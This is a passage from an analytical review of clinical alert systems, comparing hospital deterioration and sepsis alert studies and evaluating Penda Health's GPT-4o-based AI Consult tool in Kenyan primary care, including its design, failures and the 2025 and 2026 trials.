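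Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the death rate fell from 23.1% before the system to 18.6% after it, and the adjusted odds of death were 18% lower. The team visited 37.5% of high-risk patients, up from 25.3%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The alerts led to more visits and fewer patients died, which is consistent with a real benefit. The size of the effect is harder to accept, because an 18% fall in the odds is about 3.3 percentage points, or one fewer death for every three or four extra team visits. RWJBarnabas credits staff education and greater awareness as well as the alerts. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a 2024 note from an organization of nurse leaders, reports that the health system had also introduced a sepsis alert and a formal review of patient deaths. Any of these could have lowered the death rate. The mix of patients classed as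 high-risk may also have changed. If nurses recorded vital signs more often once the score mattered, the software would have added some milder cases to that group, and its death rate would have fallen even if nobody's chances had improved.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) tests the same index at one academic hospital with a stronger design, called regression discontinuity. A score above a threshold alerted nurses and physicians, who then followed a shared procedure. The study compared patients who scored just above the threshold with patients who scored just below it. These two groups are about equally sick, so a sudden jump in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert.

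The analysis included the 963 of 9,938 patients who were close enough to the alert threshold. For patients at the threshold, the alert lowered the risk of an escalation in care, defined as a call to the response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest, by 10.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from about 1 to 20. The design can't show whether the alert helped patients far above the threshold, who were in the most danger.

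The two studies of the index also treat calls to the response team in opposite ways. In New Jersey, the system was supposed to work by prompting more calls, while the other study counted fewer calls as success. Both could be right if staff in New Jersey called for help sooner and ward staff in the other study dealt with problems themselves. But fewer calls aren't necessarily good for patients, because calls would also fall if the alert procedure reassured staff that someone had already assessed the patient.

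At Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California, the remote nurses who receive the deterioration alerts contact the hospital's response team only if a patient's record concerns them. If, for example, the software raises 100 alerts, 15 of them true, and the nurses discard 70 false alerts and one true one, the team hears about 29 patients, 14 of whom are getting worse. Nearly half the calls are then justified, instead of one in seven. The review adds a short delay, and nurses occasionally discard a true alert. They also see only the record, so they can't correct for a sign that nobody entered.

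Kaiser introduced the program in stages at 19 hospitals between 2016 and 2019. The evaluation compared patients who reached the threshold at hospitals running the program with those who reached it at hospitals that had not yet started. The adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the program. The comparison avoids the error in the TREWS study because it includes every patient over the threshold. But the hospitals didn't start in a random order, so the patients or their care may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

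### Does the response matter more than the model?

Stephen O'Mahony, the New Jersey study's senior author, said the benefit "was not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". Many researchers similarly believe that results depend more on who responds and what they do than on how accurate the model is. The table sets out the evidence.

| System | Design | Who got the alert | Deaths with alerts, compared with none |
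|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN, sepsis | Randomized wards, in stages | Ward nurse and physician | 3.2% vs 3.1%; 15% lower after adjustment |
| CONCERN, deterioration | Randomized units | Whole care team | 0.55% vs 0.95% |
| Six US hospitals, kidney injury | Randomized patients | Prescribers only | 8.9% vs 8.9% |
| Nanjing, kidney injury | Randomized patients | Clinicians, by phone | 19.9% vs 17.7% |
| New Jersey, deterioration | Before and after | Response team | 18.6% vs 23.1% |
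| Kaiser Permanente, deterioration | Staged start, not randomized | Remote nurses, then response team | 16% lower after adjustment |

The kidney trials show that accuracy isn't enough, because their alerts were almost always correct and still didn't help patients. SCREEN, which used a three-item checklist for sepsis, may have saved some lives. This doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant, because the illnesses differ. Antibiotics treat the infection behind most sepsis, while kidney injury has no equivalent treatment.

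The evidence that it matters who responds to an alert is weaker than it looks. The systems that sent alerts to a dedicated team all appear to have worked, but none of those studies was randomized. Non-randomized studies of kidney alerts were much more likely than trials to find a benefit, and the same may be true here. Among the randomized trials, CONCERN had the largest relative reduction in deaths, and it showed its score to the whole care team, with no dedicated team to respond. This counts against the idea that a hospital needs special responders and fits the idea that an alert should tell people something they don't already know, which depends partly on the model.

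The explanation that results depend on what responders do has better support, though not in its usual form. The alert in Nanjing changed care far more than the one in the American kidney trial, but patients did no better. Getting staff to respond is therefore not enough either. They have to give a treatment that works, and give it earlier than they otherwise would have. This is also why a rise in tests or fluids is poor evidence that an alert helps patients.

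No study in the table kept the model the same and changed only who received the alert, so none can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the response. A Korean trial now under way won't separate them either. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a stepped-wedge trial of software that predicts cardiac arrest. The trial will compare wards before and after they start using the software, so it will measure the combined effect of the model and the response.

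A hospital group could test the idea directly by having its software calculate one score with one threshold and randomly send each alert either to the ward doctor or to the response team. If about 20% of high-risk patients die, a trial would need roughly 6,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 18%. The New Jersey study included 23,132 patients.

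## AI Consult: a language model that reviews every visit

AI Consult covers ordinary visits to Penda Health's clinics, where patients can come in with almost any complaint. A sepsis score, by contrast, screens for one illness in hospital patients whom nurses already check several times a day. Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, open day and night. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year in a supervised internship.

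Penda started with fixed rules. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that decision trees built into the medical record in 2019 and 2020, along with other quality improvement work, raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the rules covered only a few common conditions, and clinicians still made many errors in history-taking, diagnosis and treatment.

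### The first version waited for a click

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, was a button in the medical record. The clinician chose a kind of feedback, and OpenAI's GPT-4o commented on the visit in a text box. Korom and colleagues put its use at about 60% of visits. The preprint *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) combined usage records with interviews and focus groups involving 42 staff. It reports lower use, which rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months and averaged 22%. Korom and colleagues' 60% may describe a later month.

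Staff told the interviewers that whether they used the tool depended partly on how complex the case seemed. The researchers concluded that overconfident clinicians will underuse any tool they have to ask, and recommended looking for alternatives.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used the button to ask for advice. The advice led to no change in the record in 62% of these visits. The panel found a safety concern in the clinician's original notes in 37% of visits, and potentially harmful advice from the model in 7.8%.

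Clinicians adopted the harmful advice, fully or partly, in 67 of 115 cases (58%). Helpful advice reduced a risk in the original notes in only 118 visits, or 22% of the cases where it could have, by the researchers' count. Much of this gap could come from clinicians' tendency to change nothing, rather than a preference for bad advice. The researchers audited the 37 most serious cases and found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who changes nothing is counted as adopting harmful advice in such a case, but as ignoring advice when the suggestion was helpful.

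Penda's own audit of 100 earlier cases had found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of the advice was harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 cases is about 1 in 3,000, so the two sets of reviewers were probably applying different standards.

### What happens when a clinician leaves a field

The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background. It checks the record whenever the clinician finishes typing and leaves one of five parts: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines. The record software then sends GPT-4o what the clinician has entered so far, without the patient's identity.

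Each check starts a new conversation. The model receives a fixed set of instructions for that part of the visit, followed by the patient's data. The instructions describe the setting, summarize relevant Kenyan guidelines, define three severity levels and give a worked example of each. The model must return exactly one color, a reason and a recommended action.

- Green appears as a tick and means no concerns.
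- Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

A yellow alert is therefore passive, and a red alert is interruptive. Neither is a hard stop, because a clinician can acknowledge a red alert and keep the original decision.

In one published example, a child of two and a half had been vomiting. A blood test showed anemia, but the clinician recorded only bacterial tonsillitis. AI Consult returned a red alert because the diagnosis left out the anemia, and the clinician added it. In another example, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a toddler with simple diarrhea, then removed it after a red alert.

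Clinicians with the tool received an average of seven or eight replies per visit, most of which did not interrupt them. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed. Models that reason at length before answering do better on hard medical questions, but Penda found that slow replies arrived too late to use.

### A threshold written in words

AI Consult's model picks a color by comparing the visit with written definitions. It calculates no probability and has no numerical cutoff. For treatment, red covers an antibiotic for a confirmed viral illness, a wrong dose, or aspirin for a young child. Yellow covers a cough syrup of doubtful value or a drug that works but is not the first choice.

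This makes the threshold easy to read but hard to adjust. Suppose 45% of visits start with a red alert and Penda wants 30%. If the model gave a probability, staff could raise the cutoff and count the remaining alerts. With a written definition, they have to reword it or change the examples, then test the new version on real visits. Penda designed the tool so that it could switch models easily, but a new model may interpret the same words differently.

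Written definitions can also contradict each other. The instructions for vital signs list a breathing complaint with no recorded breathing rate or oxygen level under yellow, but further down they class the same omission as red. In one worked example, a four-year-old has a cough and no recorded breathing rate, and the expected answer is red. The model may give different colors for two similar children.

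The color also has to combine probability, severity and novelty. The diagnosis instructions handle novelty fairly well. If the clinician has written "appendicitis" and the evidence is incomplete, the reply should be yellow, since the clinician is already thinking about it. If the clinician has clearly overlooked a severe condition, it should be red. But these instructions don't cover a severe condition that the clinician has overlooked and that is only possible. Under the decision rule, a 5% chance of meningitis would usually justify an interruption. The instructions for clinical notes handle this case by giving a red alert when a young child has a high fever and severe headache and nobody has recorded a check for a stiff neck.

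Korom and colleagues checked the colors against the judgment of independent physicians, who looked for errors in a sample of visits. The table shows how often the physicians found an error, grouped by the last color the model returned for that part of the visit.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
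| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colors rank visits sensibly for history, diagnosis and treatment, but they don't show whether the clinician ordered the right tests. A green tick is weak reassurance, because the physicians found an error in a third of the treatment plans that had one. A clinician who stops checking because of the tick is exposed to automation bias. The physicians also found errors in more than half of the treatment plans that got a yellow reply, which clinicians may ignore.

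The physicians' ratings were an imperfect standard. When two physicians judged whether the same visit contained an error, their agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What broke

Penda first tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Checking as the clinician leaves each field gave the advice earlier, but it could cause repeated alerts. If a red alert about an earlier step appeared while the clinician was typing, clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the current field. The software then checked the half-finished notes, found them incomplete and raised another red alert. Engineers stopped the loop by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a check.

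Early versions also raised too many red alerts about missing parts of the history. These were reasonable in principle, but satisfying them would have required Penda's clinicians to drastically change how they write notes. The instructions now tell the model not to return red over side issues, such as a missing sexual history in a patient with a mild sore throat. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions similar mistaken alerts about missing blood pressure readings, which Penda doesn't routinely take in children.

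The first design showed only the red pop-ups. Clinicians who saw nothing couldn't tell whether the check had finished, so they waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added the green tick to end the wait. It also added the yellow bell, because many useful suggestions did not justify a pop-up.

Replies became slow only in live use, as more clinicians used the tool at once. Penda discovered the delay by watching clinicians work at every clinic. After engineers rewrote the code, replies took under three seconds on average. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicines, so even a fast reply came too late. Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit.

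Early in the rollout, a clinician with access to AI Consult saw an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who later died. The model had returned several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. At that time red alerts did not appear reliably, and the system did not yet record acknowledgments, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

### "Left in red" and why Penda needed coaching

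Penda mainly tracks the share of visits in which the last reply for any part of the visit was red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the software checks again and usually returns yellow or green. When a visit is left in red, the clinician did not see the alert, did not read it, or disagreed with it.

Penda could compare the figure with a control group's. From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and ran it in shadow mode, with the alerts hidden, for the rest. In the first weeks, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. Showing the alerts had made almost no difference, although Penda's reviewers thought most of them were sound.

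In March, Penda began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others weekly. Each clinician received a personal "left in red" rate and a ranking against colleagues, and managers praised those who did well. By the end, clinicians with the tool left about 20% of visits in red, compared with 40% in the control group. We can't attribute the whole difference to the coaching, because Penda was fixing the speed and visibility of the alerts around the same time. The clinicians with the worst rates also got worse again toward the end.

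"Left in red" is a flawed target because the model that raises the alert also decides whether the clinician has dealt with it. A clinician can clear a red alert by examining the patient, or just by adding a sentence to the notes. A clinician who rightly disagrees with an alert stays in red and ranks lower. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for giving injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting up all medication. Checking a sample of charts would show how often clinicians were right to leave a visit in red, and those visits should not count against them.

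Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that began in red, before the clinician had received any advice on that part of the visit, fell from 45% to 35%. It stayed at 45% to 50% in the control group, so changes to the instructions can't explain the fall. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes, which would be the opposite of deskilling. But the clinicians may have learned to write notes that the model rates better, and nobody tested them with the tool switched off.

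### The 2025 study: fewer errors on paper

The first large study came from the same rollout. OpenAI funded it, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the 108 physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. The raters did not know that the study involved an AI tool, which limits how far the company's role could have influenced their ratings.

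The study's headline figure is 39,849 visits. The two groups in its own table add up to 39,579, and the difference seems to come from swapped digits in the size of one group, which OpenAI's announcement gives as 20,859 instead of 20,589. The raters read the records of 5,666 visits. The published results for the weeks after coaching began imply roughly these error rates:

| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with it | Relative reduction |
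|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4% and diagnostic errors by 6%, and both differences could be due to chance.

Errors were far more common here than sepsis is in a hospital, which makes it easier for the tool's alerts to be right.

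The raters judged the visits from the notes without seeing the patients, so some of the measured improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care. AI Consult prompts clinicians for fuller notes, and those with the tool wrote longer ones, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. A clinician who always checked for a stiff neck might record it only when the software prompted them. The largest improvement was in history and examination, the part that depends most on what the clinician writes down. GPT-4.1 found a 22% fall in treatment errors when it rated the visits, compared with 13% for the physician raters, as one would expect if clinicians were learning to write for a language model. But clinicians with the tool also prescribed fewer wrong medicines, which changes the patient's care and not only the record.

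The median visit also took longer with AI Consult, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The tool prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits, or about one for every 48 extra minutes, though it also prevented other kinds of errors in that time.

Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the control group were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Staff filed 12 safety reports. In six, split evenly between the groups, reviewers thought an alert might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen it and acted on it. One of the six was about a young adult with chest pain who died after seeing a control-group clinician. The silent version had flagged that visit. In three other reports, all from the AI group, the model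 failed to suggest a safer course. One of those patients received a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

### The 2026 randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested whether patients did better with AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

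The trial randomized 103 clinicians, 52 to AI Consult and 51 to the same medical record without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Physicians who did not know each patient's group then judged whether treatment had failed. Failure meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

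Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

As in the SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts, the two groups probably differed in underlying risk, here because their patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. Suppose the tool cuts failures by a quarter at each of two clinics, one of which has sicker patients.

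| | Failure rate without the tool | Failure rate with it | Patients without the tool | Patients with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 4% | 3% | 300 | 600 |
| Other clinic | 1% | 0.75% | 700 | 400 |

The control group has 19 failures among 1,000 patients and the AI group has 21, because more of the AI group's patients attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. The trial's statistical model removes most of this distortion by allowing each clinic and each clinician its own underlying failure rate. Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal between the raw and adjusted results, so this explanation is an inference from how the patients were distributed. The adjusted result is the better estimate, but it is compatible with no effect. The researchers report that the estimate favored AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it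 sounds because their method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra three minutes seen in the 2025 study did not recur.

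The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, 4% neutral and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, a much better response than most drug alerts get. But the panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 521 of those, the clinician must have followed only part of the advice or none of it.

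The 4% matters because red alerts are frequent. Penda had about 660 ordinary visits a day during the 2025 study. If it used the tool for all of them and 35% began in red, its clinicians would together get roughly ten unsafe or inappropriate pop-ups a day. None of the trial's serious adverse events appeared to result from the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

### Why better notes did not produce a measurable benefit

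The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small. The researchers designed it to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Detecting the adjusted estimate of a 23% reduction would take about 40,000 patients, under the trial's assumptions about clustering. The researchers estimated that detecting an effect on rare events such as hospitalization and death would take more than 100,000.

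Trial size alone is not a full answer, because the tool probably could not cut treatment failures by 23%. In the 2025 study it lowered treatment errors by 13%. Even if treatment errors caused every treatment failure, a 13% fall in errors would lower the failure rate only from 2.0% to about 1.75%. If instead a visit with an error carries twice the risk of failure, the rate would fall to about 1.9%, and a trial would need close to a million patients to detect the difference. The tool could do better if it prevents dangerous errors more often than harmless ones, which is the purpose of the red level.

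Many of Penda's patients would also have recovered whatever the clinician did. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with illnesses that clear up without treatment. Better clinical reasoning can't do much for patients with illnesses like colds.

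The notes may have improved more than the care did. Most of the specific decisions the trial measured showed no clear change. Among feverish patients whom the trial assessed for antibiotic use, clinicians gave the correct treatment to 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults in the AI group and 5.5% in the control group. Both differences could be due to chance. After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with AI Consult, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model. That could mean fewer unnecessary antibiotics or just cheaper ones.

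The definition of treatment failure may also have misclassified some good care. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). A patient who wanted an antibiotic and didn't get one may look for one elsewhere. If such patients also return to Penda complaining of the same symptoms, a correct refusal can count as a treatment failure.

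The trial may have understated the tool's effect for two other reasons. It added no coaching or incentives, and in the 2025 study the alerts had little effect until Penda added both. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some control clinicians had probably been using AI Consult for the previous 11 weeks. If they had learned from it, their patients would have benefited too.

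Small numbers and patients who would have recovered anyway probably explain most of the missing benefit. But the prescribing and diagnosis figures did not change, so the better notes don't prove that care improved as much.

### Other trials of language-model advice

Agweyu and colleagues cite two other recent randomized trials of language models in healthcare, but both tested chatbots. The SHAKED trial in an emergency department tested advice that doctors had to open to see.

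In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) evaluated language-model decision support for health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. They judged care using on-site physicians and laboratory tests, which addresses the main weakness of the Penda ratings. A laboratory result doesn't depend on how fully the health worker wrote up the visit, and a physician at the clinic can notice what the notes leave out.
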